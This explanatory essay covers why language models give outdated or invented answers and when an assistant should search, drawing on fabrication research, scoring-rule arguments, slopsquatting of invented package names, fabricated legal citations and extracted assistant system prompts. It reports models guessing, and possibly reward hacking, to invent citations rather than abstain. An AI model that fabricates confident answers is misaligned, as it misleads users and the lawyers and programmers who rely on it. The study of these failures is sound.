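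The same study found a better signal inside the models. A simple classifier, trained on the models' internal activity to predict which facts had changed, scored between 0.80 and 0.93. It can't have detected events that happened after training, so it presumably picked up signs that a change was likely, such as a post with high turnover or a departure announced in advance. The models apparently don't use this information when they answer. In a simulation that allowed look-ups for only a fifth of the questions, choosing them with the classifier caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the decay formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Uncertainty is therefore somewhat useful in practice, even though it is poor at separating changed facts from unchanged ones. The models had at most nine billion parameters, so these results may not carry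 over to today's leading assistants.

Further training on new facts doesn't by itself solve the problem, because a model's judgement of what it knows may not improve along with its knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open models on additional facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B was the worst affected. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Training the judgement separately afterwards reversed the decline.

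### Familiarity and stable facts

The best argument for relying on familiarity is that many facts never change. For those, the second factor is 1, so only accuracy at the cutoff matters. Models also tend to answer more accurately about familiar names. Brzezinka sorted Polish people and cities into ten groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed group and 68% for the most-viewed. Its familiarity signal rose with page views and helped predict errors even after accounting for page views. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, however, the signal hardly varied with a name's popularity.

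The pattern also holds for larger models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with questions about scientists. When at least one candidate answer was among the most famous 1%, a GPT model's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, and a DeepSeek model's from 38.4% to 27.8%. An assistant can therefore reasonably give a famous scientist's birth date from memory.

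A model can recognise a name without having learned reliable facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared four Bielik models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. In all of them, internal activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. That standard was strict, because all five sampled answers had to be right and a length limit cut some of them short. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models declined to answer only twice.

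Fame also changes the kind of error a model makes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 complete 12,293 factual sentences. They blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If a wrong answer depended heavily on the name, they counted it as an error of association. For example, a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there rather than in Honolulu.

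For the least popular subjects, 5% of the answers were correct, 1% were errors of association and 94% were other errors. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 14% were errors of association and 34% were other errors. Errors of association therefore made up about 1% of wrong answers for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. They are also harder to catch, because the model's internal activity looks much the same as when it recalls a fact correctly. Existing detection methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the other errors, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors of association. These methods can therefore miss a wrong birthplace for a famous person, so an assistant may need to look up an important detail even when the name is familiar and the fact can't have changed.

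## Why do models invent answers instead of saying they do not know?

A fabrication differs from a stale fact in that it was never true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The decay formula can't predict such errors, because it covers only facts that change after the model has learned them.

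Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, attribute invented answers to how models are trained and then tested. Training a model to predict text leads it to make false statements even if the training text contains none. The tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### How predicting text leads to false statements

A model trained on text containing millions of birthdays learns that a date follows the words "was born on". If the text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model still learns that a date belongs there, but not which one. Given that text, all 365 dates are equally plausible, and 364 of them are wrong.

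Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can do the second if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The test for this is an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. A model that often mislabels them must also often write false ones:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{label}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

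err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err with the subscript "label" is the share it mislabels. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. Each person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is only about 0.005. If a model mislabels 10% of birthday statements, then at least 19% minus δ of the birthday statements it writes are false.

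The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the chosen threshold. Learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly, so its δ would be large.

To estimate how many facts a model can't know, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about their person, about 20% of further birthday questions drawn the same way will concern people the text never covered. The once-seen facts are a gauge of the missing ones, and the model may well have memorised some of them. With *N* training statements and a once-seen share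 *s*, the bound for such patternless facts is

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For *s* = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, it comes to 18%, again less δ. For national capitals, which appear constantly in training text, *s* is zero and the bound says nothing. Models rarely get those wrong.

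This account does not explain invented references well. Models have been notorious for making them up, yet few articles appear only once in the training text, because authors, journals and universities all publicise new ones. The paper's 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledges this problem and suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

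Limited memory may be part of the reason models invent answers. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that a learner that has to fit many unrelated facts into a fixed number of bits can wrongly recall a fact that was in its training data. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) show that, in an idealised setting with perfect data and the best possible training, the most efficient use of limited memory is to give some falsehoods high confidence rather than to forget facts or abstain. A model may therefore invent an answer even about a fact that its training text mentioned often.

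### Why tests reward guessing

Fabrication is still avoidable in a finished assistant, because its developer could teach it to abstain later in training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored for models still inventing answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. They examined ten influential tests, including the programming test SWE-bench and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

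Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, a misprint that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under plain grading the same guess is worth 0.6.

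| Chance of being right | Plain grading | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how their answers are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, the *Nature* version reports that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each error lost 3 points, o4-mini would average −2.10 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46.

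GPT-5-mini also lost very few correct answers by declining. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. About 9% of its extra answers were right.

The researchers also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when the scoring deducted 1 point for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern.

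Stating the penalty in the question did not make the models cautious enough. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. This is a problem for the proposed remedy, at least for models that haven't been trained on such questions.

### Objections to the argument

The two-step argument shows that common scoring rules reward fabrication, but not that they cause it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two by experiment.

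Naboulsi tested twelve open models with 900 questions about US court cases, science and medicine. A third of the questions asked for well-known citations, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for citations that don't exist. Some of the models had been trained only to predict text, while others had been trained further as assistants. The further training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for sources also raised the rate sharply in the assistants, but not in the three models trained only to predict text.

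These results fit the idea that developers reward answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi expected that if rewards were the cause, the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The trained models may also just be following an instruction to provide sources. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

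A more practical objection is that people might not want a cautious assistant. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but argues that a confidence threshold would spoil the experience of using ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA's questions, which gives some idea of how often users might go without an answer, though most people's questions are probably easier.

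*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstention helps, but objects that an assistant that abstains still fails at the task because its knowledge of the world is incomplete. Both objections are much weaker against an assistant that can search when its confidence falls below the threshold than against one that can only answer or abstain.

### What models do with invented names

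Researchers can test whether a model invents answers by asking it about things that don't exist, because any details it gives must be made up. *HalluLens* (2025) does this with mixed-up animal, plant and medicine names and with invented businesses and products, such as a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO.

The largest such test, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), has 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen took real ones apart and recombined the pieces, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They then discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the checked names did exist, but removing them didn't change the findings.

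The wording of the question strongly affected whether models treated an invented thing as real. Six widely used open models did so 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, the rates for invented terms were 6% and 42%. A model can therefore often identify a name as dubious, yet still describe the thing if the user's question assumes that it exists. An assistant deciding whether to search could start with the question of whether the thing exists.

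Model size was a poor predictor of how often models invented answers. When asked about non-existent events and works, Qwen3 invented a place 16% of the time in its 14-billion-parameter version and 43% of the time in its 32-billion-parameter version. Across the six open models, overall rates of invention ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 to 73% for Gemma 3. Llama's low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline questions, because it also declined more questions about common, real things.

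Few users ask about invented topics such as entermolecule chemistry, but many ask about obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare real names, compared with 0.31 for common ones. Testing models on invented names is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often they abstain on questions about little-known people, diseases and events.

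Even when a model declines to answer, its reply can contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found false claims about related subjects in 17% of them. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", the open model Mistral replied that the incident wasn't widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

Explicitly allowing models to say they do not know helps some far more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and allowed them to reply "NA" for an unknown species. The models failed to reply "NA" in 33.6% of cases overall. The failure rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and 92% for the smallest Llama 3.2 model in the test.

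### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malware under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent software packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

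Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates ran from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best rate in the earlier study was also 3.6%, for GPT-4 Turbo, so commercial models had barely improved on this measure. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had caught up with them. None of the five is its developer's best current model, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so today's leading models may do better.

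All five models invented the same 104 names, which an attacker could register. Attacks seem rare so far. About 1% of the invented names appeared in a registry within six months, and one of them carried malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had carried malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov's corrections show that checking for fabrication is harder than it looks. An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them came from correct code that referred to a real package by a different name. The current figures are based on two rounds of live registry checks in November 2026. An assistant with internet access could make the same check before recommending a package. The check would catch names that nobody has registered, but not those an attacker has already registered.

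### Invented court cases and references

In June 2023, a New York federal court ruled on a filing in *Mata v. Avianca* for which ChatGPT had invented ten precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the researcher Charlotin, records this case and many others around the world in which AI-generated filings contained fabricated material.

The total has grown quickly. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in the database in late May 2025, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 by 29 December, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 on 4 June 2026.

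The database shows that professionals keep relying on fabricated citations years after the first widely reported case. These counts could rise even if models haven't become worse, because more lawyers use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Nobody can calculate a fabrication rate from the database, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many errors went unnoticed.

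How often a model invents academic references depends heavily on the subject. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. But *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a 2025 study that found a rate of only 0.6% when ChatGPT answered questions on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. The subject probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models may differ too. Still, an assistant has less need to look up a classic paper than an obscure one.

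### Current fabrication rates

Some tests now avoid penalizing abstention, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines to answer. This is the scoring rule with *t* at 50%, on a scale from −100 to 100. Anthropic used a similar net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 report on that model's testing.

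When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *All evaluations*. Its net score would be 58 even if all its other answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis has revised the test since its launch, so the comparison is rough, but the revisions probably don't explain such a large improvement.

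The model that knows the most does not fabricate the least. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which reflects how readily a model gives a wrong answer when it should abstain. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to know very much, is third at 8%. A model can evidently get a low rate by declining often, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

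### How much does search help?

Search reduces fabrication by leaving fewer questions that the model can't answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess at the rest. Suppose a model can't answer 30 of 100 questions from memory and invents an answer to each. If search finds 24 of the missing answers and the model reports them accurately, six questions remain. The model will fabricate six answers if it still guesses at all of them, or three if it abstains on half.

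Kalai and colleagues also note that their proof applies equally to models with search. Under plain grading, a guess still beats "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100% even with search, because some answers aren't available, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it.

An empty results page can be evidence that a name is invented. Jung and Gonen noticed that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps often search before answering and then decline to describe things that don't exist, probably because the search finds no matches, though they give no figures for this. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, because it returns a few matches that the model may still misinterpret. They also expect it to help less in languages other than English, where real things can be hard to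 find.

Legal research tools can still hallucinate even though they look up documents in a case-law database before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools. Naboulsi points out that a tool with access to a database may not retrieve the right case, and a model can also go wrong by trusting a bad result. The tools in the study are now at least a year old. The study and Jung and Gonen's observation support searching for obscure names and citations, but neither compares the same model with and without search, so they can't show how large the benefit is.

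## When is a search worth its cost?

A search is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm from wrong answers to justify the money and time it takes. An assistant should therefore search when

$$(e_m - e_s) \times H > C$$

Here $e_m$ is the chance that an answer from memory is wrong, and $e_s$ is the chance that the answer is still wrong after a search. *H* is the harm a wrong answer does, and *C* is the cost of the search. *H* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as dollars. $e_s$ is rarely zero, because a search can miss the right page or return a bad one.

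Being unsure is not enough to justify a search. If the answer isn't available anywhere, as with an unpublished birthday, the assistant is about as likely to be wrong after searching as when answering from memory, so the search only wastes resources.

### Price and delay

Developers who build products on these models pay for each search. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the model's usual rate for the tokens it reads in the results. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists the same search fee and a charge for the tokens. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after the first 5,000 each month.

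The tokens in search results can cost more than the search fee. OpenAI charges for a fixed 8,000 tokens per search on two small, older models. Results of that length would cost 6.4 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million tokens, and 1.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million. The 1-cent fee brings the total for one search to 7.4 cents on Astra and 2.6 cents on Sol. The assumed length is plausible, since the model read 6,039 tokens in Anthropic's sample of a reply with one search. Anthropic also counts the results as input again in every later turn, although newer versions of its tool let Claude filter out irrelevant text first.

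One question can take several searches. Anthropic expects one to three for a single fact and ten or more for some comparisons. Google launched its search tool for developers at $35 per 1,000 queries (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024, *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search*). The current fee is $14 per 1,000, but Google now charges for every query the model writes, whereas it charges once per prompt for older models. A prompt that leads to three queries therefore costs 4.2 cents, compared with 3.5 cents at the launch price. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, a developer reports that fewer than 500 prompts led to well over 5,000 searches, more than ten per prompt, though other applications may need far fewer.

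Public data on search delays is much poorer. OpenAI warns that long research tasks can take several minutes, and its sample code allows up to fifteen, but OpenAI gives no typical time for a quick lookup. Suppose a lookup takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. The delay then costs 5.6 cents, nearly as much as the search itself on GPT-6.2 Astra, bringing the total to about 13 cents.

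The developer pays the search fee, but the user waits for the search and is usually the one harmed by a wrong answer. A developer that considered only the fee would make its assistant search too rarely.

### What confidence leaves out

A model's confidence mostly reflects *a*, the chance that its answer was right at the cutoff. If *u* is the chance that the fact hasn't changed since, then

$$e_m = 1 - a \times u$$

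Suppose a model's answer about who held an office at the cutoff has a 99% chance of being right, and the decay formula gives an 88% chance that the office hasn't changed hands in the six months since. If the model answers from memory, it has about an 87% chance of naming the current holder (0.99 × 0.88), so its error rate is about 13% rather than 1%.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can change whether it should search. Suppose its confidence implies a 1% error rate when it answers from memory, and the error rate after searching is 4%. Based on those figures, searching would make the answer worse. But if the actual error rate from memory is 13%, searching removes about two thirds of the errors.

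The calculation assumes that every change makes the old answer wrong, but some don't. In October 2024, Google asked Gemini who had won the Super Bowl that year. Without search, Gemini gave the result of the 2023 game but still named the right team, because the Kansas City Chiefs won both years.

### Worked decisions

Suppose a wrong answer about the office holder does 100 units of harm and a search costs 2 units. The search avoids (0.13 − 0.04) × 100 = 9 units of harm on average, well above its cost. The table compares this with other cases. All the error rates, harms and costs are illustrative.

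| Question | Error from memory | Error after searching | Harm if wrong | Harm avoided | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.01% | 0% | 100 | 0.01 | 2 | Memory |
| Film trivia for a quiz | 5% | 4% | 100 | 1 | 2 | Memory |
| Office holder | 13% | 4% | 100 | 9 | 2 | Search |
| Newest version of a program | 78% | 4% | 20 | 15 | 2 | Search |
| Safe dose of a medicine | 5% | 4% | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | Search |

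Even a perfect search for the capital of France would prevent almost no errors, so searching would make sense only if the harm from an error were above 20,000.

The film question and the medicine question have the same error rates, but a wrong dose is far more harmful, so an improvement of one percentage point justifies a search on the medicine question. The same applies to a legal question such as the deadline for an appeal. However, if the search results were less reliable than the model's memory, searching would do more damage on a medical question than on a trivial one.

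If the cost of 2 stands for the 13 cents calculated above, the harm of 100 is $6.50. The search for the office holder would still be worth its cost if a wrong answer did only about $1.45 of harm. A mistake could easily cost someone preparing a letter or a presentation more than that.

The same comparison shows when to stop searching. If a second search would lower the error rate from 4% to 3%, it would prevent only 1 more unit of harm but add 2 units of cost. The assistant should therefore answer after the first search, unless the results conflict or the question is as serious as the one about medicine.

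An assistant can also make an error less harmful by dating its information. A user who reads that a price was correct "as of June 2026" knows to check it. If a date halved the harm of naming the wrong office holder to 50, a search would still avoid 4.5 units of expected harm at a cost of 2. A date is therefore most useful when the assistant can't search or when the decision to search is close.

### Sorting questions

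An assistant can't calculate all this precisely for every question, but it can sort questions by how fast their answers change, which affects *u*, and by how widely known the subject is, which mostly affects *a*.

| How often the answer changes | Widely known subject | Little-known subject |
|---|---|---|
| Never or hardly ever | Start of the French Revolution: answer from memory | Details of an obscure court case: search, and admit it if nothing turns up |
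| Every few years | Prime minister of a large country: search once the model's memory is a few months old | Head of a small charity: search |
| Every few months | Newest version of a popular program: search | Price of a specialist tool: search, preferably on the seller's own site |
| Daily or faster | Football scores or breaking news: always search | Results of a local league: always search |

With the illustrative figures for the office holder, searching is worthwhile once the error rate from memory exceeds 6%. That threshold is the 4% error rate that remains after searching, plus the 2% obtained by dividing the search's cost of 2 by the harm of 100 from a wrong answer. A model that was 99% sure at its cutoff reaches a 6% error rate after about two and a half months for an office that changes hands every four years, and after 19 days for a price that changes once a year. Claude Fable 5.1's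 memory is 158 days old, so on these figures it should look up any fact that changes more often than about once every eight years.

Obscure facts can justify a search even if they never change. If a model is right about a little-known person's birth date only 40% of the time, and a search raises this to 80%, the search avoids 40 units of harm at the same cost of 2. Anthropic's lists of when Claude searches mostly focus on how quickly information changes. Reasons to search include recent events and current prices, while Claude answers questions about established facts directly. The lists don't separate well-known facts from obscure ones, such as the details of a 1950 court ruling, which a model may invent. Anthropic's general rule does, however, mention information outside the training data.

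Some requests don't fit into the table because they hardly depend on outside facts. These include writing a poem, translating a paragraph or summarising a document the user has supplied. The assistant can do them without searching, unless the user asks it to include something current. If the user explicitly asks it to look something up, it should search, whatever the subject.

Many questions combine a stable concept with a current detail. If someone asks how income tax brackets work and how much they would owe this year, the assistant can explain brackets from memory but should look up this year's rates. Suppose its explanation is 99% reliable and the rates change on average once a year. After six months, the chance that both parts are right is only 60%, even though most of the text is correct. One search for the current rates corrects the part that may be out of date.

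An answer may need current facts that the question doesn't mention. Someone who asks how to apply for a passport may not mention the fee, but a good answer will probably include it. An assistant that classified the question as one about a stable procedure would state the fee from memory. It is safer to check which facts the answer will contain and search for the ones that could have changed.

### Google's search score

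In October 2024, Google introduced dynamic retrieval, a feature that let developers control when Gemini 1.5 searched. The model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much the answer would benefit from a search, and the software searched if the score reached a threshold, set to 0.3 by default. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick explain that not every prompt needs a search, and that searching adds cost and delay.

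Google published five example scores with comments. The last column applies the default threshold.

| Prompt | Score | Google's assessment | Result at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about peonies | 0.13 | Search not needed | Memory |
| A toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Search not needed | Search |
| An Asian-inspired guacamole recipe | 0.55 | Search helpful but not required | Search |
| What Google's Agent Builder is and how it bills for search | 0.72 | Search needed | Search |
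| The winner of the latest Formula One race | 0.97 | Search needed | Search |

The default therefore triggered a search for the toy, although Google commented that the model could rely on its knowledge. A threshold of 0.6 would have separated the two prompts that needed a search from the other three. But the low default may still make sense if a missed search does more harm than an unnecessary one. A search might also reveal that the manufacturer has recalled the toy.

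The scores are hard to interpret as probabilities, because a search surely doesn't have a 13% chance of correcting an error in a poem about peonies. They are more useful as a ranking, and Google advised developers to collect typical questions, sort them by score and choose a threshold that suited their product. The score left out the harm of errors, but developers could account for it when choosing the threshold. For example, a medical service could set a lower threshold than a recipe app. But a product with a single threshold would still treat a trivial question and a dangerous one the same way if they had the same score.

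### The reported 10% rule

Unofficial copies of ChatGPT's instructions contain a different threshold. OpenAI has not published these instructions, so their wording is uncertain. *GPT-5 Thinking System Prompt*, a copy posted by secureyourself7 in August 2025, requires the model to verify an assumption if there is more than a 10% chance that it has changed. A separate rule requires a search if the model has at least a 10% chance of misremembering something. The post gives the copy's accuracy as over 95%, but that figure comes from asking ChatGPT to compare the copy with its own instructions, which is weak evidence.

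A second copy, *GPT-5 Thinking*, differs on this point. It requires a search when there is a 10% chance of error. When there is a 10% chance that a fact has changed, it requires an answer based on a search to cite a source for that fact. This copy is partly a summary, so it may have left out the other rule. Both copies also call for a search whenever information could have changed recently, and for medical, legal and financial questions where accuracy matters.

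Many facts pass a 10% threshold soon after the knowledge cutoff. An office that changes hands every four years on average passes it in five months, and a product version that lasts four months passes it in 13 days. The August 2025 copy lists GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, more than a year earlier. By August 2025, the rule would cover any fact that changes more often than about once a decade.

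Whether 10% is the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If searching leaves a 4% error rate, a 10% error rate from memory justifies a search only when a wrong answer is at least 17 times as bad as having to search. In the office holder example it was 50 times as bad, so the threshold should have been 6%. The separate rule for medical, legal and financial questions makes sense because wrong answers to them can do much more harm.

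Separate tests for change and misremembering also miss some cases where the combined risk justifies a search. If a model has a 9% chance of having misremembered a fact and the fact has a 9% chance of having changed, neither test triggers a search, even though the answer has a 17% chance of being wrong. A single threshold for the combined error rate would catch this case.

Both rules also rely on the model to estimate small probabilities, and Elbadry and colleagues' tests suggest that models may do this badly. The model may therefore treat the 10% rule as a general instruction to check when in doubt. The same copy tells it to browse if it is "on the fence".

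### What replaced Google's threshold

Google dropped the adjustable threshold with Gemini 2.0. According to Google Cloud, only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 support dynamic retrieval. Google's documentation from February 2025 says that from Gemini 2.0 onwards, the model decides when to use search as a tool. It can also search several times and combine search with other tools, such as running code. According to Google's current documentation, Gemini 3.8 Flash likewise analyses the prompt and decides whether a search could improve the answer.

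The new method is more flexible because the model can look up one detail, read the result and then decide whether it needs another. But developers lost a simple control, since they could make the older models search every time by setting a threshold to zero. In the forum thread *googleSearchRetrieval on gemini 2 flash*, one developer asked how to do the same with Gemini 2.0. A reply guessed that Google lets the model decide in order to save money.

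A search could slightly improve almost any factual answer, so an assistant should also consider whether the improvement is worth the cost. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* explains the charges for Gemini 3 using a request about Albert Einstein's life, for which the model might write separate queries about his early life and the theory of relativity. This is a billing example and doesn't show how often Gemini searches in practice. The facts of Einstein's life are widely known and no longer change, so for a short summary, those searches would probably cost more than they were worth.

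## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do?

AI companies mostly use ordinary sentences, rather than numerical thresholds like Google's, to tell their assistants when to search. Anthropic used to tell its assistant to answer and offer to search when it was unclear whether a search was needed. Between May 2025 and May 2026, it changed this advice to searching first. OpenAI's advice to developers moved the other way, from a strict rule towards judgement.

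### Where the wording comes from

Anthropic publishes only some of its instructions. According to its *System prompts*, the company releases one version of the core system prompt for its current models and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. Outsiders know the search instructions only from copies that users have extracted from Claude and posted online.

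Such copies are weaker evidence than an official text, because a language model may make mistakes when repeating a very long text. The copies of Anthropic's prompts look fairly reliable, though. The one Willison examined in May 2025 opened with the text Anthropic had published itself. Two posted copies of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 describe Anthropic's products differently, but their main section on searching is identical.

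### From offering to search to searching first

In May 2025, Anthropic's search instructions for Claude 4 were 6,471 tokens long, by Willison's count. Anthropic told Claude to search only if the information was newer than its knowledge cutoff, the topic changed rapidly or the question needed real-time data, and to answer questions about stable subjects from memory. If it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to "answer directly but offer to search".

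Answering from memory and then offering to search saves searches, but it leaves the user to decide whether the answer needs checking. Someone who asks who runs a company may get the name of last year's chief executive, followed by an offer to look it up. The offer helps only if the user doubts the answer enough to accept it, and users have little reason to doubt an answer that sounds confident.

The 2025 instructions also contradicted themselves. Claude was supposed to search immediately on time-sensitive topics, but the latest news was on a list of questions that never needed a search, along with Python loops and the signing of the US Constitution. This was probably a drafting mistake.

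By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had replaced the offer to check with a requirement to search. A copy of the Opus 4.8 prompt dated 28 May opens its rules on Claude's behaviour with a section called "search_first". Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies or what is newest in a category. The section explicitly requires this even when Claude is confident, and it forbids the earlier approach of answering from memory and offering to check.

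Willison suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to. If that applies here, Claude had been giving prices and the names of office holders from memory and offering to check them, largely in line with the 2025 instructions.

The new rule does not cover every fact about the present-day world. The same prompt lists the capital of France among the questions Claude should answer without searching, along with special relativity and where Marie Curie studied, even though countries do occasionally move their capitals. Claude therefore still has to judge which facts could plausibly have changed, though it no longer has to judge whether its own confidence is good enough. This is a sensible change, since Elbadry and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to which facts have changed.

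Some cues come from the wording of the question. Claude should treat "current" and "still" as signals to search. It should also search by default when a present-tense question is about something that seems settled, such as whether a country is democratic. These cues work even if the model's memory is badly out of date, but they are crude, because some present-tense questions, such as what temperature water boils at, don't need a search.

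### Partial recognition and version-like names

The Opus 4.8 prompt also warns Claude that "partial recognition isn't current knowledge". The warning covers specific products, models, software packages and recent techniques. For example, Claude may know what a software library does but not that its developers have since renamed half its functions.

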